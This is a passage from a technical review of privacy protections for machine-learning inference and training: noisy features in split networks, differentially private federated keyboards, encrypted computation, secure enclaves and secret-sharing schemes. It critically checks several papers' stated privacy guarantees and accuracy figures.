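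Arden's time also depends on a fast connection. Its paper says that the features take up less space than the raw data, but as Ryu and colleagues describe the network, the phone's three layers produce 65,536 features per picture, as in the example above. At 32 bits per feature, 100 pictures come to 26 megabytes, and sending them within 3,267 ms requires at least 64 Mbit/s. Either the test connection was that fast or the phone sent the features in a more compact form that Arden's paper doesn't describe. At 4 Mbit/s, sending the 26 megabytes would take 52 seconds. Even if Arden's computation were instant, it would need about 51 Mbit/s to match MobileNet's time.

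The paper doesn't time an upload of the raw pictures, which would be the natural way to measure how much time the protection adds. Running even the small part of the network that Arden keeps on the phone warmed the processor by 9 degrees over 3,000 pictures.

### Should the noise go into early or late layers?

A later split takes the device more time, and published results conflict on whether it also reduces the accuracy lost to noise. In *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference*, Ryu and colleagues found that noise reduced accuracy less when the device ran fewer layers. Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024) found the opposite in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, but they studied training, in which devices and a server train a split network together. They got the best balance of accuracy and privacy by adding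 noise in the device's later layers, while noise on the raw picture reduced accuracy the most.

The two teams clipped the features differently. Ryu and colleagues set the bound B as Arden does, from the largest feature in each training picture. B was between 230 and 250 after one layer, between about 7,500 and 16,400 after two, and between about 7,800 and 10,700 after three. Since the noise scale is 2B/ε, adding the second layer made the noise 30 to 69 times as large.

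That wouldn't matter if every feature had grown by the same factor. But B depends on the largest feature in each picture, so if a few features become much larger than the rest in the deeper layers, the noise obscures most of them. Pham and colleagues limited every feature to between 0 and 1, so a few extreme values couldn't increase the noise on the rest.

The two studies also trained the device's layers differently. Ryu and colleagues took them from a network trained on other images and kept them fixed, so a later split left fewer layers on the server that could learn to cope with the noise. Pham and colleagues trained both parts with the noise present, so the device's layers could learn features that stand out from it. Training can't do this for raw pixels. Pham and colleagues themselves suggest that noise added at a later layer does less harm because it passes through fewer layers that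 might amplify it.

Neither comparison holds the real privacy guarantee constant. Pham and colleagues treat the sensitivity as 1 at every layer, but when d features can each change by 1, the L2 sensitivity is √d. In their CIFAR-10 network, √d is about 55 for the raw picture, 181 after the first layer and 91 after pooling. Noise of the same size therefore gives a weaker guarantee in a layer with more features, and the server also has more noisy numbers to combine. These two effects could explain some of the apparent advantage of later layers over the raw picture. In a related result, accuracy fell slightly when Pham and colleagues added noise after pooling, which they attributed to the smaller number of features.

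The reported accuracy confirms that the stated ε doesn't cover whole pictures. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.3% when every device used ε = 2, but if that ε covered whole pictures, accuracy on ten balanced classes couldn't exceed 45%.

Arden's results suggest that where the noise is added may not matter much for accuracy once the server has trained on noisy features. When Wang and colleagues added noise to the input or after any of the phone's three layers, accuracy stayed between 97.2% and 98.0% on MNIST and between 87.8% and 88.7% on SVHN.

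If a device clips the whole feature list to an L2 norm of C, the sensitivity is 2C at any layer. Depth still matters because it affects the number of features and how far apart the classes lie within the clipped region. Both usually make later layers a better choice, as Du and colleagues found with BERT, but a late split leaves most of the computation to the device.

Pham and colleagues also propose shrinking the message by having the device run a small extra layer after adding noise. This layer resizes the features to the dimensions of the original picture, and the server feeds the result into a complete network. In their tests, accuracy stayed about the same and reconstructions became worse. They report that resizing cuts communication by a factor of about 5.3, assuming the features start as 32 grids of 16 by 32. But the pooling in their network should produce grids of 16 by 16, which would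 make the factor about 2.7. The resized message still has 3,072 numbers, so at 32 bits each it is four times the size of the raw picture.

### Sending noisy features by radio

Most devices turn features into bits before sending them, but in Seif and colleagues' October 2025 work on wireless sensors, the strength of a radio signal represents each number directly. The sensor clips its features to length C, compresses them with a matrix, adds Gaussian noise and transmits the resulting r numbers. The server rescales these numbers, estimates the original features and runs the rest of the network. Seif and colleagues call the privacy guarantee feature differential privacy. With a single sensor, it covers any two clipped feature lists.

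The delay is proportional to r, the length of the list the device sends, because each number takes one use of the radio channel. At a million uses a second, a list of 784 numbers takes 0.8 ms and a list of 25,088 takes 25 ms.

The effect of r on accuracy depends on ε. When privacy is strict, each extra number brings in more noise than useful information, so a short list works better. In Seif and colleagues' tests, longer lists began to help at around ε = 10. They also prove a minimum accuracy of

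P₀ · (1 − MSE / m²)

where P₀ is the accuracy without noise, MSE is the expected squared error of the whole recovered feature list, and m is how far the features can move before the server's answer changes. This minimum says nothing at the ε values they plot. If some other clipped feature list would get a different answer, m can't exceed 2C. With 784 numbers and a matrix that only discards directions, the squared error is larger than m² unless ε is in the hundreds, so the formula gives a minimum of zero.

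The paper also considers an eavesdropper who picks up the signal. Suppose the eavesdropper has perfect reception, and let D be the greatest possible length of the compressed list before noise, and σ the noise's standard deviation. The eavesdropper's squared error, in the worst case, is then at least

D² · rσ² / (D² + rσ²)

As r grows, this approaches D², the greatest possible error from ignoring the signal and guessing all zeros. A shorter list lowers the minimum because the formula measures the total error in recovering the compressed list, and there are fewer numbers to get wrong. This doesn't necessarily mean that speed conflicts with privacy, because a shorter list also gives the eavesdropper less information about the picture.

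The conflict between privacy and latency is weak. With noise set by the classical rule at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, sending a single number keeps the eavesdropper's minimum error at 99% of D². At ε = 10, one number gives 48% and ten give 90%. A designer therefore has little reason to send a long list just to increase the eavesdropper's error. The main limit on shortening the list is the server's accuracy.

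Seif and colleagues say the error bound holds for any attacker, including a neural network, but their derivation considers only attackers who rescale the signal. An attacker who has learned what typical features look like could do better. Seif and colleagues also show that a sensor with very many antennas can direct its signal so that an eavesdropper elsewhere receives almost nothing useful. This doesn't protect the user from the server, which is the intended receiver.

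Their noise formula has two problems. The proof requires a constant of 16 in the noise variance, but the theorem states 8, which makes the standard deviation too small by a factor of √2. The proof also uses a very loose bound on how much the random matrix can stretch the features. For large matrices, that bound is nearly three times the typical stretch or more, which outweighs the missing √2, so the error probably does no harm in practice. Since the matrix is fixed in advance, a designer could calculate its exact stretch instead of relying on the bound.

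The formula also relies on the classical Gaussian rule, which gives slightly too little noise at the highest ε values in their accuracy plot, which extends to ε = 10 and beyond. At ε = 10, the true δ is about 0.000023 instead of the stated 0.00001. The settings listed for the plot are much further off. With features clipped to a length of 100 and a matrix that doesn't change lengths, ε = 10 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 97, but the listed variance of 0.1 gives 0.32. Seif and colleagues may have varied the noise to produce the plot, but they don't say so.

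### Twelve cameras transmitting at once

An earlier design has several devices send features at the same moment. *Over-the-Air Collaborative Inference with Feature Differential Privacy* (Seif, Nie and colleagues, 2024) places 12 cameras around an object, each running most of an image network. The cameras' radio signals add up in the air, so the server receives the sum of the features directly. Sending features from all 12 cameras takes as long as sending them from one, instead of 12 times as long.

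The noise adds up too, so each camera can add less. When each camera takes part 90% of the time, the combined noise has about 3.3 times the standard deviation of one camera's noise. But each camera's privacy then depends on the others' noise. Someone who picks up one camera's signal separately, for example with a directional antenna, faces only that camera's noise. The guarantee is therefore weaker than local differential privacy, which a device enforces by itself.

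In *Collaborative Inference over Wireless Channels with Feature Differential Privacy* (2024), the same team adds a rule for which cameras transmit. Each camera runs a small classifier and sends its features only if the classifier is fairly confident of its answer. Because this decision depends on the private picture, the camera adds noise to the confidence score before deciding. The privacy loss from the score adds to the loss from the features. On a dataset of objects in 40 classes, the rule improved accuracy most when the noise was strong.

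| ε for the features | All cameras treated alike | Only confident cameras send |
|---|---|---|
| 3.98 | 50.5% | 56.1% |
| 6.31 | 73.9% | 77.7% |
| 10 | 82.8% | 83.9% |

Here too the listed settings don't match the stated ε. With a noise variance of 0.1, a clipping bound of 100 and a weight of 1/12 for each camera, the paper's theorem gives an ε of at least about 39. Seif and colleagues may have used other settings for these results, but they don't report any.

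Even a correct ε would not hide the object from the server. In the 12-camera design, neighbouring inputs differ by the removal of one camera's features, so the guarantee hides only what any single camera contributed. All 12 cameras view the same object, so the server can still identify it from the other 11 cameras' features.

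## How does noise on features compare with differential privacy for a whole model in federated learning?

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, learns which words to suggest from what people type on their own phones. Google protects this training with differential privacy by clipping and adding Gaussian noise, which can also be done in split inference. But in Gboard the noise hides one phone's contribution to a total from thousands of phones, so it reduces accuracy far less than noise on a single message.

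### One round of training

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how a round works. The server sends the current model to several thousand phones that are charging and connected to an unmetered network. Then:

1. Each phone trains the whole model on its owner's typing and subtracts the parameters it started with from the ones it ended with. The difference, Δ, is the phone's update.
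2. The phone clips the update to an L2 norm of at most C, as a split-inference device does with its features. Here the list has 2.4 to 6.4 million numbers, one for each parameter.
3. The server adds up the clipped updates.
4. The server adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation zC to every number in the total, divides by the number of phones and uses the result to change the model.

The factor z is called the noise multiplier. Xu and colleagues trained a model to predict the next word in British English, using 6,500 phones per round, z = 7 and a clipping bound of about 5. The noise on each total then has a standard deviation of about 35, and dividing by 6,500 reduces it to about 0.0054.

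Neighbouring inputs here are two sets of phones that differ in all the data on one phone, so the guarantee covers everything a person typed, not just one sentence.

Even such small noise adds up over millions of parameters. For a model with 2.4 million, the noise on the average update has a length of about 8, while the update itself can't be longer than 5. Training still works because it lasts for thousands of rounds. Xu and colleagues use DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of all updates and reuses the same noise across blocks of rounds. After 1,000 rounds, the total contains at most ten separate draws of noise. The noise is then at most about three times as long as after one round, while the updates have had 1,000 rounds to accumulate.

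### Who adds the noise

When the server adds the noise, each phone's update arrives without any, and an update can reveal a lot. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) describes an attack on the federated training of Gboard's next-word model that recovered with high accuracy the words a person had typed, and often their order. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack. Server noise limits what people can learn from the finished model, but phone owners still have to trust the server's operator.

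Each phone could instead add enough noise to protect its own update. This is local differential privacy, and as with noisy features, users don't have to trust the server.

Phones can also produce the noise jointly, using a method called secure aggregation. In a common version, each pair of phones agrees on secret random numbers, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel in the total, so the server can read the total but no single update. Each phone also adds a small share of the noise, and the shares combine to the full amount. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's earlier system combined secure aggregation with noise from the phones. Xu and colleagues trained two of their models with secure aggregation but had the server add the noise, so it saw the exact total.

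Joint noise has the same weakness as the combined noise of the 12 cameras. Each phone adds only a small share of the noise, which gives its update almost no protection if someone obtains that update outside the aggregation.

### What averaging does to the noise

Suppose 10,000 phones each clip their updates to a length of 1, and the designer wants ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 for one round. The classical Gaussian rule then requires σ = 9.7. The server needs only the average update, and the noise left in each number of that average depends on who added it:

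| Who adds the noise | Noise on each update | Noise on the average | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each phone, in full | 9.7 | 0.097 | 10,000 noisy updates |
| The phones jointly | 0.097 | 0.00097 | One noisy total |
| The server | None | 0.00097 | 10,000 exact updates, or one exact total with secure aggregation |

When each phone adds its own full noise, the draws partly cancel. The sum of n draws has a standard deviation of 9.7 · √n, so the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 9.7/√n, or 0.097 for 10,000 phones. If the server adds noise once to the sum, that falls to 9.7/n, or 0.00097. Local noise is therefore √n times as large, which is 100 times here. Matching the server's accuracy with local noise would take 100 million phones.

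If each update has 1,024 numbers and the phones' updates are largely similar, a typical number in the average is about 0.03. Local noise is three times that size, and central noise is about a thirtieth of it.

For a single query, n = 1, and both formulas give 9.7. Averaging the features from 10,000 cameras would give an accurate estimate of what cameras see on average, but the user wants an answer about one image. The device sends only one message about that image, and the accuracy ceiling described earlier applies to that message whatever noise the designer chooses.

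Results from two companies fit this argument. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports simulated training of an Apple model that chooses which app should handle a request to a virtual assistant. The model's accuracy was 85.6% without federated learning or noise. With central noise at ε = 2 and δ = 0.000001, it was 85.2% with 10,000 devices a round and 83% with 1,000. The larger run also processed ten times as many examples, so the noise accounts for only part of the difference between the two runs.

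In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard on typing data from different numbers of people. With 1.9 million people, private training lowered the share of next words the model predicted correctly from 28.70% to 27.44%. With 6.8 million, the share fell only from 28.64% to 28.46%. The larger run also used more public text beforehand, but the team credits the number of users for the improvement.

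### The guarantees that keyboards state

Google states its guarantees in zero-concentrated differential privacy, which has a single parameter, ρ. For one message with Gaussian noise, ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), where Δ is the sensitivity, and the ρ values of repeated messages add up. For any δ, a standard conversion gives an ε of at most

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

SwiftKey's team used δ = 10⁻⁸, so the table converts Google's figures to the same δ.

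| Model | Stated guarantee | ε at δ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 Gboard models, 2023 | ρ between 0.2 and 2 | 4.0 to 14.1 |
| Gboard's English production model, as reported in 2026 | ρ = 0.641 | 7.5 |
| English model from Gboard's new system, 2026 | ρ = 0.215 | 4.2 |
| SwiftKey, 2025 | ε = 14 | 14 |

Daly and colleagues compared the two English models in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected were about the same with both. Training took three weeks in the new system, compared with two months for the production model.

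The privacy gain comes largely from better scheduling. In the old system, phones joined whenever they were available, so in a 5,000-round run one phone could take part in eight rounds, some only 561 rounds apart. The new system collects all the data before spreading it evenly across rounds, so each phone's data appears in at most three rounds, at least 1,822 apart. It reaches ρ = 0.232 with a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old system would have needed 9.54.

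The training data now leaves the phone, which encrypts it and uploads it to protected server hardware for training. Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because the phones approve in advance which programs may use the data. Microsoft's training was not federated in the older sense either, because the company trained on typing data it had collected.

SwiftKey's ε may also be too low for the people who typed the most. Some people in the smaller dataset had contributed about 67,000 sentences and others only 20. Abouelenin and colleagues gave every sentence the same chance of selection but allowed each person only one sentence per batch. With 280 million sentences and batches of about 64,000, someone with 67,000 sentences would appear in nearly every batch, while someone with 20 would appear in about one in 200. If the calculation of ε assumes that everyone appears equally often,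 the true ε for the heaviest typists is well above 14.

Gboard, SwiftKey and Apple's app selector all run the finished model on the phone. SwiftKey's model takes up only about 6 megabytes. The phone sends no query to a server, so there are no features to protect. Feature noise becomes relevant when the model is too large for the device or the model's owner wants to keep it secret. In those cases, private training can't replace feature noise, as the hospital example showed.

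Gboard's ρ of 0.215 leaves the keyboard's performance unchanged, but using the same privacy budget for one split-inference query would make a picture classifier nearly useless. If the device clips features to a length of 1, the sensitivity is 2 and the noise needs a standard deviation of about 3.05. Across 1,024 features, the noise would be 98 times as long as the feature vector. Even with only two classes and ideal features, the server would classify about 63% of pictures correctly.

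This comparison slightly favors Gboard because it uses a weaker definition of privacy. Gboard's guarantee compares a phone taking part with the same phone being absent, so Gboard sets its noise relative to C rather than 2C. Under that definition, the device running the classifier could halve its noise, and the server would be correct about 74% of the time. For Gboard's guarantee to cover any two possible updates from one phone, its ρ would have to be up to four times as large.

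### Training on noisy features

Some systems add noise to features during training. Each device runs the first layers on its training pictures and sends the noisy features and their labels to the server, which trains the remaining layers on them. The noise is local, as in split inference, but the server can learn from many pictures, so it could in principle learn an accurate model even if each message is almost useless individually.

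In *Learning from Differentially Private Neural Activations with Edge Computing* (2018), Mao, Yi and colleagues split the training of a face recogniser between a phone and a server. The phone runs the first layer of VGG-Face, a 16-layer network, normalises the output and adds Gaussian noise. The server runs the other layers and returns the corrections that the phone needs to train its own layer. On 4,324 photographs of 158 people, the team reports strong privacy and high accuracy at ε between 2 and 5.

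That ε covers a single feature. Mao and colleagues count two datasets as neighbours if they differ in one small patch of pixels and its label. Their formula for a whole picture multiplies ε by the number of positions in the feature grid and subtracts a small constant. With the 224-by-224 pictures that VGG-Face normally uses, there are 50,176 positions, so ε = 2 becomes about 100,000. The formula leaves out the 64 features at each position, so the provable figure could be higher. They also derive a much smaller privacy loss for the updates to the server's weights, but this doesn't protect against the server, which receives the features themselves.

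Jiang, Lou and colleagues note in *Differentially Private Collaborative Learning for the IoT Edge* that Mao's system achieves much weaker privacy at the server than stated. Their own system has a similar flaw. Its devices add Laplace noise to the 3,920 features they send for each picture of a handwritten digit, and the trained model reaches 99.18% accuracy at ε = 5 and 84.33% at ε = 1. Jiang and colleagues prove that each feature can change by at most 2√63, but they scale the noise in their experiments to √63 and never add up the changes across the features. The ε they can prove for a whole picture is therefore up to 7,840 times the stated one. They also normalise pictures in batches of 64, so changing one picture alters the features of the other 63, and their proof doesn't account for this.

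The accuracy ceiling can't always expose such errors in training, because it limits accuracy on noisy queries, and a model trained on thousands of noisy pictures may classify clean ones very well. But Mao and colleagues also added noise when testing, so the ceiling applies to their system. The formula they fitted to their training accuracy, 1 − 2/(e^ε − 1), gives 69% at ε = 2. If that ε covered whole pictures, the limit for 158 equally common people would be 4.5%. Some people appear in many more of the photographs than others, which raises the limit, but it would still be far below 69%.

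During training, the device also sends each picture's features repeatedly. After 30 passes with fresh noise, the server can reduce the noise by a factor of about 5.5 by averaging the messages, provided the device's layers haven't changed. Mao and colleagues account for this repetition when they fine-tune a network whose first layers stay fixed. With fixed layers, though, the device could send one noisy copy of each picture's features, and the server could train on that copy any number of times without weakening the privacy guarantee.

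Repetition also uses a lot of data. At 224 by 224 pixels, a phone in Mao's system would send 12.8 megabytes per picture on every pass. A phone in Xu's federated system sends one update of about 10 megabytes per round for a model with 2.4 million parameters, no matter how many sentences its owner has typed.

*DeepGuess*, a system described in *Privacy-Preserving Offloading in Edge Intelligence Systems with Inductive Learning* (2023), uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it. The device extracts features, adds local noise and sends the result. The sensitive data stays on the device and is not used directly in the server's training. This approach removes the need for a public dataset or a pre-trained network to build the device's layers. The paper reports over 50% less data transfer than existing methods, with similar or better accuracy.

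Devices in such a system may need different amounts of privacy, and this can lower accuracy for the ones that need more. Pham and colleagues had five devices train a digit classifier with a server. Accuracy was 99.2% with no noise and averaged 73.4% when all five devices added noise at a stated ε of 2. When only one added noise, its accuracy fell to 66.3%, while the other four still reached 98.8%. Pham and colleagues think the server's layers lose their ability to handle noisy features while they train on clean ones. Their remedy is to train the server's layers on extra, noisier copies of the clean features as well. This problem doesn't arise in Gboard's training, because the noise is added to the total and everyone receives the same model.

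Noise on features has also failed in training on one-dimensional signals. *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models for Privacy Preserving* (2020) measured how closely each of 16 feature channels resembled the raw signal after the device added Laplace noise. Some channels still leaked information about the signal, and the paper reports an unacceptable loss of accuracy.

*DiffusedSplitFed* replaces calibrated noise with a trained diffusion model and claims no formal differential privacy. It trains a network to outline skin lesions, parts of embryos and regions of ultrasound scans, using data split unevenly among five clients. In the simplest version, the client adds random noise to the features, then uses a small network to remove much of it before sending them. This small network is trained to reproduce the original features, which helps the server's task but could also help an attacker.

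For each batch, the client picks one of 1,000 noise levels at random. At the ten lowest, the features keep more than 99.9% of their size and the noise has a standard deviation below 0.05. Training makes 120 passes over each client's pictures, so a given picture has about a 70% chance of being sent at least once at one of those ten levels. In the most elaborate version, the client adds noise only to an encoding of the label and feeds the original features into the denoising network, so no noise level could give those features a differential privacy guarantee.

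### Why equal ε values don't mean equal protection

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that compares noisy queries with private federated training on the same data. *Assessing differentially private deep learning with Membership Inference* (Bernau, Grassal and colleagues, 2019) comes closest. It compares local noise on training records with central noise added during training, though without federated learning or split networks. It then tests the finished models with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether particular records were in the training data. The table shows the ε values at which each kind of noise reduced the attack to about chance.

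| Data | Local ε per record | Central ε |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 6,382 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Shopping carts | 60 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Researchers' collaborations | 2,000 | 1.7 |
| Faces | 6,250 | 1.5 to 2.1 |

Accuracy at a given level of protection was also often similar, although central noise did better on faces and local noise on a shopping dataset whose test data differed from its training data. Bernau and colleagues conclude that ε alone is not suitable for comparing the two approaches, and that a large local ε can be a sound alternative to a small central ε.

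The second conclusion holds only for attackers who see the finished model. Local noise is meant to protect people from whoever collects the records, and the experiment didn't test an attacker who holds the noisy records. A local ε of 6,382 on hospital data means ε = 1 for each of 6,382 yes-or-no entries, so each noisy entry is correct 73% of the time. If two patients' records differ in 50 entries, an attacker who holds a noisy record could tell which of the two patients it belongs to more than 99.9% of the time. A server that receives noisy features is in the same position as that attacker.

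The two approaches differ partly in what an attacker has to infer. Central differential privacy limits what the output reveals about one person's contribution to a dataset. *When differential privacy meets NLP* (2021) explains that local differential privacy has no central dataset, so membership inference is a poor test of it. Local differential privacy limits how well an attacker can infer a person's actual value from the noisy message.

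Other people's data also gives central training some protection that ε doesn't measure. Differential privacy is defined against an attacker who may know every record except one. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) studies attackers who know only the general distribution of the data. Because they are uncertain about everyone else's records, they have more trouble telling whether one person took part, so a large central ε can still stop them. The paper also shows that its weaker guarantee, which covers only these attackers, becomes identical to local differential privacy when there is a single record. A query has no other records to create that uncertainty, so evidence that a large ε works for federated training doesn't show that it works for feature noise.

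*SplitFed* (2020) uses both kinds of noise while five clients train a digit classifier. One privacy budget, fixed at an ε of 0.5, covers the training of the clients' part of the model. The other covers noise added after the first layer using PixelDP, a method designed to stop small changes to pixels from altering a classifier's answer. Accuracy was about 40%, 64%, 73% and 77% with a feature ε of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and 78% without feature noise. The paper adds the two budgets together when it discusses the trade-off with accuracy, but they aren't interchangeable. The first limits what the trained model reveals about a training record, and the second limits the effect of a small change to a picture, so their sum doesn't measure either protection.

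The table compares the three uses of noise. Its federated learning figures for device work and data sent apply to the older form, in which phones do the training.

| | Federated learning with differential privacy | Noise on a query's features | Training on noisy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is protected | One person's whole contribution to training | The input of one query | Each training input, but usually not its label |
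| From whom | Anyone who sees the finished model, and also the server if the phones add the noise | The server and anyone who intercepts the message | The server and anyone who sees the finished model |
| When the budget is spent | During training, with no further cost when people use the model | At every query | Each time a device sends an input with fresh noise |
| Device work | Trains the whole model, usually while charging | Runs the first layers while the user waits | Runs the first layers and often helps train them |
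| Data sent | About 10 MB per round for 2.4 million parameters | About 4 KB per query for 1,024 features | Features for every training input, often on every pass |
| Accuracy | Close to that of an unprotected model when millions of people take part | At most 23% on ten classes at ε = 1 | High in several tests, but at an ε that doesn't cover a whole input |

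## When would encryption, secure hardware or running the whole model on the device be better?

A device that runs the whole model sends no features, so the server has nothing from which to reconstruct the input and the device doesn't need to add noise. Other methods still use a server but protect the input with encryption, secure hardware or several independent operators. All of these approaches, including running the model on the device, can give much more accurate answers than correctly calibrated noise, but each is slower, puts more work on the device or requires the user to trust somebody.

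### Running everything on the device

On-device inference is the baseline for judging every other method. The model gives the same answer as it would on a server and works without a connection. But some models are too large for the device or too valuable for their owners to hand over, and a smaller model may give worse answers, as one did in PRISM's tests.

The user still has to trust the device, because malware that controls its operating system could read the input directly. Kovacs (2026), in *Apple Reveals How Secure Exclaves Shield Camera and Microphone Data*, reports that Apple isolates the sensor data on HomeView and new iPhones from the main operating system. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, describe a similar protection from Google that runs AI tasks in a separate virtual machine on the phone. This should keep personal data safe even if an attacker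 takes over the rest of the system.

### Computing on encrypted features

With homomorphic encryption, the server can compute on the features without decrypting them. If the device encrypts two numbers, a and b, the server can combine the encrypted numbers so that the result decrypts to a + b or a · b. Neural networks consist mostly of additions and multiplications, so the server can run the network's layers this way and return encrypted scores that only the device can read.

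CKKS, an encryption scheme suited to neural networks, can't compare numbers, so it can't compute ReLU, which has to check whether a number is negative. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (Li, Zhang and Au, 2026) replaces ReLU with (αz)² + z, where z is the feature and α is learned during training.

In their scheme, published in August 2026, a Raspberry Pi (a small, cheap computer) runs the first four convolutional layers of a modified VGG-16. It encrypts the resulting 401,408 features and sends them to a nearby edge server, which runs one more layer. A larger cloud server runs the remaining layers, and the Pi decrypts the scores it gets back. In the tests, both servers were isolated parts of one 96-core machine, and the team calculated how long sending the data would take instead of measuring it. The table gives the times for CIFAR-10,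 with images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels.

| Step | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|
| Pi runs the first layers | 0.66 |
| Pi encrypts the features | 16.6 |
| Edge server runs one layer | 214.5 |
| Cloud server runs the rest | 800.3 |
| Sending the data | 0.9 |
| Pi decrypts the scores | 0.25 |
| Total | 1,033 |

The total was about 17 minutes per picture, and almost the same on PathMNIST, a set of medical images in nine classes. These are averages over 224 pictures that the servers processed in parallel. The cloud server took about 50 hours to process the whole batch, so nobody would have received an answer within two days.

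The modified network had the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, 88.53%, with or without encryption. An ordinary VGG-16 reached 93.40%, so the loss of about five points comes from changing the network to suit the encryption. Under LDP, reaching 88.53% on ten classes would require an ε of at least 4.2.

Li and colleagues report that their scheme is 12.9 times as fast as running the whole network encrypted in the cloud, which they estimate would take 13,357 seconds per picture. This is doubtful because they also measured a cloud time of about 40 seconds per billion operations, which gives about 1,250 seconds for the whole network and a speed-up of only 1.2 times. The early layers may take longer per operation because their grids are larger, but the paper gives no separate figure for them. The edge server also seems to slow the system down. It spends 214.5 seconds on a layer that the cloud server could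 run in about 75, but the planning method considers only splits that give the edge server some work.

The scheme compares even less well with running the whole network on the Pi. The Pi's four layers account for about 30% of the network's operations, so at the same speed the Pi could run the whole network in a little over two seconds. Encrypting the features takes nearly eight times as long. The scheme makes sense only because the model's owner lets the Pi hold no more than 0.3% of the parameters.

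The encrypted features also take up about 95 megabytes per picture, compared with 0.15 megabytes for the raw picture. Li and colleagues assumed a connection of 1,000 Mbit/s, but at 4 Mbit/s the upload would take more than three minutes.

Homomorphic encryption is practical when the server has much less to do. Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, which lets people search their photos for landmarks, uses it to compare one embedding with a database. Apple described the process in October 2024:

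1. A model on the phone looks for a part of the photo that might show a landmark and computes an embedding for it, with 8 bits per number.
2. The phone works out which section of Apple's database is most likely to contain a match, and encrypts the embedding.
3. The server compares the encrypted embedding with the landmarks in that section and returns encrypted similarity scores.
4. The phone decrypts the scores, and another model on the phone chooses the landmark.

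The phone has to specify which section the server should search, and this could reveal something about the photo. The phone therefore adds noise to the traffic by mixing fake queries with the real ones, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. The embedding needs no noise because it stays encrypted. Apple states a guarantee of ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.000001 for each user's photo library.

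*Scalable Private Search with Wally* describes the underlying search method, in which each phone needs fewer fake queries as more phones take part. The system can process eight million queries in 117 minutes. Its privacy guarantee, unlike LDP's, depends on other people's queries and on the relay.

### Secure hardware that proves what it runs

A server can also decrypt the query inside an enclave, the kind of protected processor area that SpliTEE uses. To show that the enclave is genuine and runs the right program, the processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains a digital fingerprint of the program. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches an approved program, the device encrypts its query so that only that enclave can decrypt it, then sends it. The enclave runs the ordinary model on the original input, so the answer loses no accuracy.

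The user still has to trust the chip's designer, who could add a way to copy data, and whoever approves the programs. An approved program may also contain mistakes.

Google's Private AI Compute uses secure hardware to run Gemini models on data from phones. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) states that a user's data is inaccessible to anyone else, "including Google". In an outside review commissioned by Google, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found strong protection against a rogue employee, but not against a decision by Google as a whole. Google designs the AI chips, and the phone relies on Google's internal systems to check the attestations. Those systems could approve a modified program that copies users' data.

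Anderson and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware that processes the data can find a way to extract the data. They say that homomorphic encryption is many orders of magnitude too slow for a modern AI model. They also found that the encrypted messages reveal the length of the request and the answer, because the system doesn't pad them. The time of a request can also reveal, for example, when an email or call arrived.

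The 2025 design of Private AI Compute discards a user's data after each session. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a new layer that keeps data across devices. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) reports that this layer is planned. Stored data would give an attacker more to steal than the data from a single session.

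Apple's equivalent, Private Cloud Compute, first ran only on Apple's own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centres, and that the full protections would be phased in over the summer. For components that could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest vendor shouldn't be able to fake it. Apple publishes the software for inspection, but its devices accept only software Apple has approved.

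Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) argued that attestation in the original design of Apple's Private Cloud Compute gave users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owned the keys. Software flaws are a separate risk. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher received $150,000 for finding one in the system.

### Dividing the features among several servers

A device can avoid relying on one operator by splitting its data among several servers. In classical secret sharing, the device splits a number x into a random number r and the difference x − r. If r is drawn uniformly and the subtraction wraps around at a fixed limit, neither part alone reveals anything about x. Servers can add shares separately, but they have to exchange messages to compute steps such as ReLU, which makes large neural networks slow to run.

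*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, August 2025) describes PrivDFS, a system that avoids those exchanges. The device runs one convolutional layer, blurs and mixes the features, adds some Gaussian noise, and scatters patches of the feature grids among three shares. Each server runs its own network on one share, and the device combines their outputs into an answer. The servers must not pool their shares.

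Liu and colleagues attacked the system with a diffusion model trained on similar but not identical data. In the table, the attacker holds one of the three PrivDFS shares, and a lower SSIM means a worse reconstruction.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 SSIM | Face-attribute accuracy | Face SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split inference, no defence | 96.79% | 0.952 | 91.31% | 0.840 |
| Shredder | 92.35% | 0.782 | 90.76% | 0.615 |
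| PrivDFS | 92.53% | 0.432 | 90.81% | 0.129 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by more than four points, although the paper's abstract says there is no loss. PrivDFS does reduce the device's work. To resist the attack equally well, an ordinary split needed about 70 times as much computation on the device as PrivDFS on CIFAR-10, and about 93 times as much on faces.

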